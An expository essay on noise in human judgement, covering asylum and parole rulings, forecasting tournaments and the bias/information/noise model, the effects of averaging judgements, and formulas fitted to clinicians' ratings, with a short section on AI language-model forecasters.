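Most pattern noise stays hidden, however. If two judges each grant 30 of the same 100 claims, they might choose the same 30 or entirely different ones, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 60 claims. In general, the share of identical cases on which judges with grant rates p and q would disagree lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Court records can't show where in that range the true figure lies. They also can't show what a judge would have decided on another day, so researchers can only check whether rulings shift on average with a recorded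 factor, such as the time since the last break or the temperature outside.

### Refugee Roulette

Asylum protects people who would face persecution in their home country. In the United States, immigration judges employed by the Department of Justice decide many asylum claims, and an applicant who loses will probably have to leave. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed immigration judges' decisions from January 2000 to August 2004, concentrating on 78,459 claims by people from fifteen countries that produce many successful applicants.

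The Atlanta court granted 12 percent of these claims and the San Francisco court granted 54 percent. For Chinese applicants, the rate was 7 percent in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. Different cities may attract different applicants, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also compared judges in the same courthouse who had each decided at least fifty claims from the same country.

| Court | Applicants from | Court's grant rate | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
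|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Colombia | 30% | 5% | 88% |
| New York | Albania | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco | India | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | China | 36% | 9% | 81% |

The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims. By the formula above, the lower rate is six standard deviations below the court's average and the higher rate is ten above it, so chance cannot explain either. In Miami, the two judges at the extremes would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 identical Colombian claims.

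The gap between a courthouse's two most extreme judges exaggerates the typical difference between its judges, but half of the Miami judges granted either less than 15 percent or more than 45 percent of Colombian claims. One judge who moved from New York to Miami in 2003 was severe in both places, granting 11 percent of claims in New York, where the court's average was 52 percent, and 6 percent in Miami, where the average was 23 percent.

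The Bayesian Investor Blog's review of the Kahneman book *Noise* repeats the Miami range and attributes it "purely" to the judge. That is slightly too strong, because cases were assigned only nearly at random. Some courts sent unaccompanied children's cases to a particular judge, administrators moved some cases to even out workloads, and a case that returned to court usually went back to its first judge. Such exceptions could shift a judge's grant rate by a few points, but they could not explain an 83-point gap.

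Some of the level noise was associated with the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent, and the difference persisted when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues held other recorded factors constant. But among the asylum officers who hear many claims before they reach a court, men granted slightly more than women, 44 percent compared with 41 percent. Male and female judges had also had different careers before their appointment, and 29 percent of the women had defended immigrants or poor people at non-governmental organisations.

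Ramji-Nogales and colleagues stress that an outlying judge is not necessarily wrong, since a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly in a court full of overly strict colleagues. They therefore recommend better training and stronger appeals instead of quotas. Their data on asylum officers also suggest that consistency is achievable. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent, while several other offices were highly consistent. They think supervision and quality checks could explain the difference.

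If the judge matters this much, many rulings should be predictable without reading the file. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues could predict the ruling in about 80 percent of cases on the day a case opened, knowing only the judge and the applicant's nationality. Nationality is a legitimate clue because some governments persecute more people than others, but the judge's name should not help predict the outcome.

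### Asylum rulings in 2025 and 2026

The spread in judges' asylum grant rates has not narrowed since 2004. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco the rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent, and in New York from 2.6 to 92.4 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was also more than 84 percentage points in Boston, Sacramento and Arlington.

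These ranges probably overstate level noise, because grant rates fell steeply during the period and not every judge served throughout it. A judge who left in 2022 and one who arrived in 2024 worked under different policies, so their averages would differ even if they had the same standards. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) also cautions that a judge's denial rate reflects the types of case on the docket and whether the applicants are detained.

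The same report shows how much a judge's level can change. By June 2026 judges were granting asylum in 5.5 percent of cases, down from 38.2 percent in August 2024. Some 279 judges, about 38 percent of the bench, had resigned or lost their jobs over two fiscal years, and the government had hired many replacements. But of the 130 judges who decided cases in every year from 2021 to 2026, three quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

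A court that denies nearly everyone has little room for noise. At an average grant rate of 5.5 percent, two randomly chosen judges would disagree on at most 11 percent of identical cases on average, whereas at 30 percent they could disagree on 60 percent. A lower grant rate limits disagreement whether or not the denials are correct. If a fifth of applicants had valid claims, courts granting 5.5 percent would be consistent but would wrongly deny most of those claims.

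### Parole boards before and after lunch

Level noise explains differences between judges, but not why a single judge would rule inconsistently. The most famous explanation for such inconsistency comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* puts the number of rulings studied at 1,112. According to Prison Legal News' *Israeli study shows parole decisions may be affected*, eight experienced judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. A prisoner's chance of parole was about 65 percent at the start of a session, fell to between 10 and 20 percent by the end, and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

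In an interview that LAist published, Kahneman accepted the obvious explanation that the judges were tired and "depleted", and so inclined to default to refusing parole. If he was right, a prisoner's place in the queue affected the ruling about as much as anything in the file.

Critics have attributed the decline to the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued in 2011 that the order was not random, because prisoners with lawyers tended to appear soon after a break and the prison a prisoner came from could also affect when they appeared. Andreas Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that a judge who never tired could produce much the same curve. Suppose the judge wants to end each session at about a certain time, and so avoids starting a long case just before lunch. If hearings that end in parole take longer than refusals, the last slots go to quick refusals, and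 the long cases wait until after the break, where they raise the success rate.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections on newly collected files from the same parole system. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. The sample began with 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and fell to 804 rulings after the exclusion of postponed hearings and requests that were not new applications for parole, among others. In these rulings, the chance of parole fell from about 60 percent at the start of a session to about 30 percent late in the longest ones. With the prisoner's record and other factors held constant, each further case lowered the chance by 1.38 percentage points (standard error 0.32), so the tenth prisoner's chance was about 12 points lower than the first's. The 2011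 study had found a far steeper fall.

Differences in who had a lawyer explain some of the decline. Prisoners among the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference in parole rates of about 3 points between early and late cases. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

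Glöckner's explanation implies that long cases should cluster at the start of a session, but Meier and colleagues found no relation between a case's position and its length. Judges also received each file only just before ruling on it, which made it hard to save a long one for later. Leaving out the first three or the last three cases weakened the decline but did not remove it.

Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later in a session were more likely to return to prison, by 0.89 points for each position, and this should make a reader more cautious. They conclude that early release prevents crime. But if a lost chance of parole is the only reason for this pattern, each parole must lower the chance of return by 0.89/1.38, or about 64 points, when only 42 percent of all the prisoners returned. The standard error is 26 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. Later prisoners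 may also have been worse risks in ways that the judges noticed and the data did not include. That would explain both the refusals and the returns to prison, even if the judges were not tired. Meier and colleagues found that the recorded traits other than legal representation, such as past imprisonment and behaviour in prison, hardly varied with position. They calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole decline in parole.

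Favourable rulings therefore probably do decline during these hearings, though probably by much less than in the 2011 figures. The cause is still unclear, because hunger, fatigue and mood would all produce a similar curve. The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Plonsky and colleagues (2019), cited by Meier and colleagues, found that asylum judges, who decide up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant the earlier ones.

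### Heat

The claim that temperature affects rulings has held up less well. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, matched about 207,000 American immigration rulings from 2000 to 2004 with that day's weather. When it was 10 degrees Fahrenheit hotter outside, judges were 6.55 percent less likely to rule in the applicant's favour, a drop of about one percentage point, even though they sat in air-conditioned rooms. Heyes and Saberian suggested that heat affects mood and willingness to take risks.

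The legal scholar Holger Spamann (2022) re-analysed the data and traced the result to coding errors, data errors and sample selection. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two thirds and left a range of plausible values that included zero. Spamann then extended the sample to cover 1990 to 2019. In this larger sample, judges were if anything slightly more generous on hot days, and the data ruled out an effect of the size first reported. Sentences by federal district judges from 2003 to 2017 showed a similar pattern. Asylum rulings therefore provide no good evidence that heat makes judges harsher.

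### The case before

A judge's previous decision may also influence the next one. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue examined about 150,000 asylum decisions. They suspected that judges underestimate how often several strong claims occur in a row by chance, and so grow suspicious of the next applicant after granting a claim. This mistake is the gambler's fallacy, which also leads a roulette player to expect black because red has just come up.

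Across all the decisions, judges were about half a percentage point less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one. The effect reached 3.3 points only among judges with moderate grant rates who heard similar cases in a row on the same day. Among those judges, it was 5.5 points when two previous grants were compared with two previous denials. These larger figures come from smaller parts of the data, so they are less certain than the half-point average, although one would expect the effect to be strongest in these conditions.

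Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary asylum claim looks weak because it follows a powerful one. Meier and colleagues report the opposite pattern in parole hearings, where judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner. Prisoners came in vans from their prisons, so similar prisoners may have arrived together. This would hide any gambler's fallacy among the judges.

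### What a true effect would explain

Even if all of these effects were real, they would account for only part of occasion noise. Nobody has measured how often a parole or asylum judge would reverse a decision on seeing the same file again. If judges did so about one time in six, as fingerprint examiners did on disputed prints, the occasion noise variance would be 0.0835.

When something shifts the chance of a "yes", it adds the square of the shifts' standard deviation to this variance. For parole in 2011, the calculation assumes that the chance falls evenly from 65 to 15 percent, which gives a standard deviation of 50/√12, or 14.4 points. For parole in 2025, it assumes a fall of 1.38 points per case and a standard deviation of four in queue position. For heat, it uses the original, uncorrected estimate and assumes that days vary by 10 degrees. For the previous case, it uses the 3.3-point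 effect and a grant rate of 30 percent.

| Influence | Typical swing | Share of occasion noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the session, 2011 estimate | 14.4 points | 25% |
| Place in the session, 2025 estimate | 5.5 points | 4% |
| Previous decision | 1.5 points | 0.3% |
| Heat, before correction | 1.1 points | 0.1% |

A named influence would account for a large share of the occasion noise only if the 2011 figure were right, and later data do not support it. In the other rows, at least 96 percent of the occasion noise comes from something else. Fingerprint examiners changed their minds in quiet testing conditions, mostly about prints that were hard to read, and rulings on borderline asylum claims may be unstable for the same reason.

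These shares could be too low, because an average effect can hide larger ones. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, a review that draws on half a million asylum decisions, argues that irrelevant factors have the most influence when a judge has only weak views about the legally relevant facts. Borderline cases fit that description. If a judge's place in the session affected only one case in five, the same average decline would mean a decline five times as large in those cases, and the share of occasion noise due to place in the session would rise from 4 to about 18 percent.

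Judges may also respond to heat in opposite directions. If heat made half of them harsher and the other half kinder by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, although heat would be changing rulings in every courtroom. In *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all*, Gelman criticises the Kahneman book for overlooking this possibility in its claim that "wherever there is causality, there is correlation". He borrows a counterexample from the economist Rachael Meager, in which a driver presses the accelerator on a hill just enough to keep the speed constant. The pedal affects the speed, but the two show no correlation. Court records of this kind can therefore be used to estimate an average effect, but not to show that there is no effect.

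### Weak studies and the book *Noise*

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate occasion noise with many such results. The Bayesian Investor Blog's review lists doctors who order more tests in the morning and university admissions officers who give academic marks more weight on cloudy days. Brill's *Cutting through the noise* mentions a study of 1.5 million cases in which judges passed tougher sentences after the local football team lost. With a sample that large, researchers can detect differences far too small to matter to any one defendant, so the number of cases doesn't show how large the effect is.

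In a blog post, *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, Gelman endorsed a broader complaint by the social scientist Gaurav Sood. Sood thinks the book's subject is important and its approach interesting, but he argues that its recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. Gelman's example is a study of calorie labels on menus. Diners supposedly reacted more strongly to the calorie count when they read it before the name of the dish, and the book cites as support a larger effect among Hebrew speakers when the label was on the other side. Gelman adds that research is itself a product of human judgement, so the book's authors, who found noise everywhere, should have been warier of single striking findings.

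The criticism weakens the book's explanation of occasion noise much more than its evidence that noise exists. The Miami range, the spread among the 208 federal judges given the same sixteen cases, and the finding that pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier diagnoses do not depend on any theory about hunger or mood. They would still need explaining if every study of weather, meals and football were thrown out.

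Whether stable pattern noise or occasion noise is larger probably depends on the task. The book treats stable pattern noise as the larger problem, according to *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review. That is plausible for sentencing, where judges gave the same facts very different weights. Among the fingerprint examiners, however, occasion noise made up about two thirds of system noise variance.

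Sood's objection is most serious for the book's advice, because a weak study of first impressions is poor support for a rule about how to run a meeting or order interview questions. A court or company that adopts such a rule can test it by auditing the same people on comparable cases before and after, which would give better evidence on whether to keep the rule than a result about menus.

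## Forecasters in a geopolitical tournament: how much of the error is noise

Forecasts, unlike most court rulings, can be checked against what happened, so researchers can compare noise with bias instead of measuring noise alone. One set of forecasts comes from four geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held between 2011 and 2015. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää 2023, slides) reports that five university groups took part and that more than 20,000 people made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions.

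In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year, which it did not. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

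One of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters. It randomly assigned some to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate one another's predictions. Each year it also picked the most accurate 2 percent, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the following year.

### Bias, information and noise

The error equation needs another term here, because a forecaster who says 25 percent can judge the evidence correctly and still be 0.75 away from the outcome if the event happens. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits forecast error into three parts. It introduces them with a game where people predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads.

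A player estimating the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads should say 25 percent if they know nothing about the tosses. A player who has seen the first toss should say 50 percent after heads and 0 after tails. These answers vary from round to round, but the variation is correlated with the outcome, so it reflects information. A player who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 36 percent before any toss, which is bias. Another player mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss and also says 50 percent or 0, but this variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is noise.

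The full model applies the same idea to world events:

1. Each event has a hidden score Z\*, the sum of everything that bears on it, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ\*, so the share of events that happen is Φ(μ\*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. A forecaster forms an impression Z of that score. Bias is the average of Z minus μ\*. Information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z\*, and runs from 0 to 1. Noise, δ, is the rest of the variance of Z.
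3. The forecaster takes the impression to be free of bias and noise, and reports the probability p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)).

The third step is to assume that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise. The model requires this because forecasters who knew them would correct for both, and their forecasts would then be indistinguishable from those of less informed people who had neither.

For untrained people working alone, the estimates are −0.89 for μ\*, 0.46 for bias, 0.34 for information and 0.91 for noise. On a question with average evidence, a forecaster with this much information but no bias or noise would say 14 percent. Bias raises the answer to 30 percent. If noise then pushes one forecaster up by a standard deviation and another down by one, they say 74 and 4 percent, although they are equally well informed.

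Satopää and colleagues estimated the model for two groups at a time, such as trained and untrained forecasters, and assumed that everyone in a group had the same expected bias, information and noise. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and the forecasts in place 30 days before each outcome. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They treated all parameter values as equally likely at the start, then used a sampling program to draw thousands of sets of values in proportion to how well each set explained the forecasts and outcomes.

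Each set of values implies an expected Brier score for both groups, and the difference between the scores must be divided among the three components. The division depends on the order in which the components are changed. Suppose one group answers 0 or 100 percent at random, for a score of 0.5, and another predicts perfectly. If the random group gets perfect information before its noise is removed, its score doesn't change because the noise hides the information, so removing the noise afterwards accounts for the whole 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the group always says 50 percent and scores 0.25, so each step accounts for 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, which in this example attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

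They checked the method on simulated data with known values and in a pilot experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game. Some people saw more rounds of play, some saw rounds with random errors added, and some saw rounds with errors that all ran in one direction. The model's estimates matched these changes.

### What training, teams and selection improved

The table gives each gain as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

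| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
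| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every gain, and nearly all of the gain from training. This was surprising because the project had designed the tutorial to correct biases. It taught people to find out how often similar events happen, to average predictions from several sources, and to beware of overconfidence. Among people working alone, estimated bias barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45, while noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the tutorial helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into consistent numbers.

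Part of the surprise comes from how the model defines bias and noise. In the model, bias is only a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Overconfident forecasts are too close to 0 on some questions and too close to 100 on others, so overconfidence counts as noise. If the tutorial made people less overconfident, the improvement would appear as a reduction in noise, even though psychologists regard overconfidence as a bias.

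The superforecasters' row is weaker evidence about causes than the other rows, because the project selected them for their low scores, and a very noisy forecaster was unlikely to qualify. The model also reproduces only part of their advantage. Their actual score was about 43 percent lower than the trained teams' score, while the three gains add up to 33 percent.

Satopää and colleagues also estimated how much of each group's Brier score would disappear if its forecasts became perfect. Removing noise accounts for 49 to 56 percent of the score, removing bias for 17 to 35 percent, and gaining full information for 15 to 27 percent. Full information means knowing the future, which nobody can do a month ahead, so noise makes up an even larger share of the error that people could realistically remove. Untrained people working alone scored 0.21, which is worse than the score of about 0.15 they would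 have got by answering 19 percent, the rate at which the status quo changed, to every question. Their noise and bias worsened their scores more than their knowledge of world affairs improved them.

This noise differs from the system noise in the earlier audits. If two forecasters disagree because they have read different reports, they differ in information, but an audit that only compared their answers would count the difference as noise. Conversely, a false rumour might mislead every forecaster about the same question. Comparing their answers would not reveal the error, but the model counts it as noise if such rumours push forecasts up as often as down. The model also has only one noise figure for each group, so it cannot distinguish a habitual alarmist from an erratic forecaster. Satopää and colleagues concede that the figure could include systematic effects that their model leaves out.

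### AI forecasters under the same model

Satopää and Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later worked with colleagues to apply the model to AI. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026), they trained five copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. Each copy learned from a different proper scoring rule, a rule under which the best strategy is to report the probability one believes. They then tested the copies on 965 new questions, with five answers to each.

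Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Most of the gain came from lower bias, as the copies learned to give lower probabilities. For the copy trained on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, lower bias cut the original score by 6.1 percent, lower noise by 2.6 percent and more information by 1.3 percent. For the copy trained on the Brier score, the figures were 5.8, 0.4 and 3.7 percent, in the same order. Two of the other copies became noisier than the untrained model.

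People who took the tutorial improved in nearly the opposite way, although the two studies used different questions and the AI received summaries of relevant news with each question. The difference between the logarithmic and Brier copies is better supported, because it persisted when Turtel and colleagues trained each copy three times. The two copies were almost equally accurate but made different kinds of error, which matters to anyone who plans to average their forecasts.

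### What averaging removes

Suppose that *n* forecasters share a bias *b*, and that each one's remaining error has variance σ². If those remaining errors are independent, the mean squared error of the average forecast is

b² + σ²/n

Averaging n independent judgements divides the noise variance by n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. For the surveyors in the first section, the squared bias b² was 1 and the noise variance σ² was 5.67. The average of twelve independent surveyors like them would have a mean squared error of 1.47, and bias would make up 68 percent of it, compared with 15 percent for a single surveyor.

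Errors are seldom independent. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum of all the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which is the earlier formula for a panel of judges in another form:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so n correlated forecasters do the work of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones.

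| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 12 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Decision System Engineering* describes a further danger in averaging twelve judges whose lasting errors correlate at 0.9 but whose occasion noise is independent. Averaging cuts the occasion noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's verdicts become steadier and look more trustworthy, but they remain almost as biased as a single judge's.

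The classic example of successful averaging is the ox-weighing competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 800 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) describes a case in which averaging worked less well. A Dutch casino chain offered visitors a €100,000 prize for guessing the number of objects in a transparent container. In 2015 it held 22,186 casino chips. The 407,622 guesses had a geometric mean of 41,278, which is 86 percent too high, and the ordinary mean was far worse because a few people guessed enormous numbers. A year earlier the geometric mean had been 32 percent too low. Averaging so many guesses removed almost all the noise but not the error that the guessers shared.

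Averaging probabilities can add bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that when they averaged the forecasts of untrained people, the reduction in noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, but increased bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. A forecast of 3 percent can err much further upwards than downwards, so noise moves the average towards 50 percent. Converting each probability p to Φ⁻¹(p), averaging those values and converting the result back removes nearly all of this extra bias.

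### Asking the same person twice

If part of one person's error changes from occasion to occasion, averaging that person's own guesses should help too. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008. They asked people for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later, and found that the average of the two was more accurate than either guess alone, with a larger gain after the delay. Zwaan (2014) reported a preregistered replication with Flemish psychology students. Averaging helped again, but the advantage of waiting did not reappear.

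In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had 101 students in Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events. Averaging two guesses gives a smaller error than picking one at random only when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than a random pick, while guesses of 110 and 80 average 95. The students' first and second guesses straddled the true date only 7.9 percent of the time, and averaging them cut the error by 0.3 percent.

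Other students had to assume that their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why before guessing again. Averaging their two guesses cut the error by 4.1 percent, while averaging one student's guess with another student's cut it by 7.1 percent. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion from oneself, obtained this way, is worth about half as much as someone else's. Critics reanalysed the data and found that the advantage of these instructions disappeared under measures unaffected by how often people repeated the same answer. The original measure was the median gain over the 40 questions, so it was zero for anyone who gave the same answer twice on more than half of them.

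The casino data allow a more precise comparison, because about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Let L be the variance of the errors that stay with a person and O the variance of the errors that change between guesses. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes O and leaves L. Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves (L + O)/T. The two are equal when

T = 1 + O/L

After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that averaging endless guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people. Lasting differences between people therefore had about twice the variance of occasion noise.

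The correlation between guesses was above 0.8 when they were made at the same moment and about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart. Allowing for unlimited delays raised T to between 1.75 and 1.99, so occasion noise was then estimated to be nearly as large as the lasting differences. The players chose their own delays and could talk to one another between guesses, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a quick repeat test understates occasion noise.

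For the disputed fingerprints, where occasion noise made up about two thirds of the variance, the same formula gives a T of 3. An examiner who could judge a print repeatedly, forgetting it each time, would do as well as three examiners who each judged it once. AI models can do this because they keep no memory between separate answers. In Turtel and colleagues' test, taking the median of five answers lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and the Brier-trained copy's from 0.165 to 0.161. Most of each model's error remained, as one would expect when all five answers come from the same model.

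### When disagreement is worth keeping

Satopää and colleagues warn at the end of the 2021 paper that reducing noise risks "inducing too much uniformity in how forecasters interpret signals". The averaging formula shows how this could make the average forecast worse. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.1. The average of twelve forecasts then has an error variance of 0.175. If a course teaches everyone the same method, it might cut each person's variance to 0.6 but raise the correlation to 0.6. Every forecaster would be more accurate, but the error variance of the average would more than double, to 0.38, because the part of the error they share would grow from 0.1 to 0.36.

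The tournament gives this worry only limited support. Working in teams reduced bias as well as noise, perhaps because the project had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to challenge one another. But the superforecasters did develop a shared error. About ten days before the outcome, they became more biased than ordinary teams because their forecasts of unlikely events were too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were competing for rank. Someone who thinks an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent gets a slightly better score nearly every time, but a terrible one if the event happens.

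AI advice could spread a shared error much further. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of AI models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and finds that the two already had similar patterns across types of question before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. The paper infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and that consulting them may "amplify and rigidify" mistakes that people would otherwise have had a chance to notice. The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five types of question, so the real similarity could be much weaker. The mechanism is still plausible, since a forecaster who consults a model trained on the newspapers they read gets back an opinion close to their own.

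Disagreement is most valuable when people know different things. Suppose that in the coin game one player sees the first toss and the other sees the second. If both tosses land heads, each player forecasts 50 percent, so their average is also 50 percent, although their combined information would justify 100 percent. Over many rounds, one player alone has a Brier score of 0.125 and the average of the two scores 0.094. If they told each other what they saw, they would score 0.

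The 2022 study of averaging methods by Satopää and colleagues found a similar difference in the tournament. People who worked alone each had different pieces of information, especially close to the outcome, when news was coming in. Their forecasts were combined more accurately by a method that pushed the average further from 50 percent, on the assumption that they held different evidence, than by plain averaging. Among teammates who had already shared what they knew, the remaining disagreement was almost all noise, and that method lost its advantage. This supports collecting independent estimates first, as the kingfisher programme did, and then having people exchange evidence without requiring them to agree on one figure.

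Turtel and colleagues suggest that AI models trained under different scoring rules might also complement one another in a group, but they did not test this. Any such benefit depends on someone combining the judgements before acting on them.

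## Clinicians and bail judges as teachers of a model

Averaging reduces noise only if several people judge each case, or if one person judges it several times. A method that takes less work is to fit a formula to someone's past judgements and use it to judge new cases. Hammond's followers fitted such formulas to describe how people weigh evidence. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested whether a formula could also be more accurate than the person whose judgements it was fitted to.

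### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician rated the same 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between a clinician's ratings and those diagnoses.

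For each clinician, Goldberg then found the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings as a weighted sum of the scores. He did not use the diagnoses for this step, so the formula could capture only how the clinician already used the scores.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical clinician's formula | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
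| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate of the 29 formulas | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The largest gain was 0.07 and the largest loss 0.01. Goldberg also ran a fairer test, fitting each formula to a tenth of the patients and comparing it with the clinician on the other nine tenths. The formulas were more accurate in 72 percent of these comparisons.

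An equation from Hammond's tradition explains the size of the gain:

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ, the accuracy of the best possible weights, was 0.46. G, the correlation between the predictions of the clinician's formula and those of the best formula, averaged 0.68. Rₛ, the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the predictions of the clinician's formula, averaged 0.77. C measures whether the part of the ratings that the clinician's formula misses contains valid information. It was 0.08, so that part contained a little.

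Replacing the clinician with the formula raises Rₛ from 0.77 to 1, which adds about 0.07 to accuracy (0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23). It also removes the second term, lowering accuracy by about 0.05 (0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64). The difference is the small net gain in the table.

The scatter that the formula discards contains occasion noise, such as the effects of boredom or fatigue, and some stable pattern noise. If a clinician always reacted strongly to one rare combination of scores, the formula would omit that habit, because a weighted sum can't express it. Each clinician rated each profile only once, so the data do not show how much of the scatter is noise of each kind. The formula keeps the clinician's general weights, including the mistaken ones. The accuracy of the 29 formulas therefore ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, varying about as much as that of the 29 clinicians.

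Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians improved accuracy more than modelling one of them, because it also cancelled differences in how they weighted the evidence. The average had so little scatter that a formula fitted to it gained only 0.04 from consistency and lost 0.05 by leaving out real insight. Goldberg found no reliable way to pick the best clinician to model without using the diagnoses. The clinicians whose ratings a formula could predict best were no more accurate than the others.

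These correlations don't measure level noise, because rating everyone two steps too high doesn't change a clinician's correlation. The diagnoses were also human judgements, and Meehl had left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear. The formulas might have done better or worse on those patients.

### Later studies and random weights

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pools 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and that of their formulas was 0.64. The 2008 version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The 0.64 is probably too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth could not test the formulas on new cases. Four fifths of the tasks also came from laboratories, where experimenters often generate the right answers themselves, so judges have little extra knowledge that a formula would miss.

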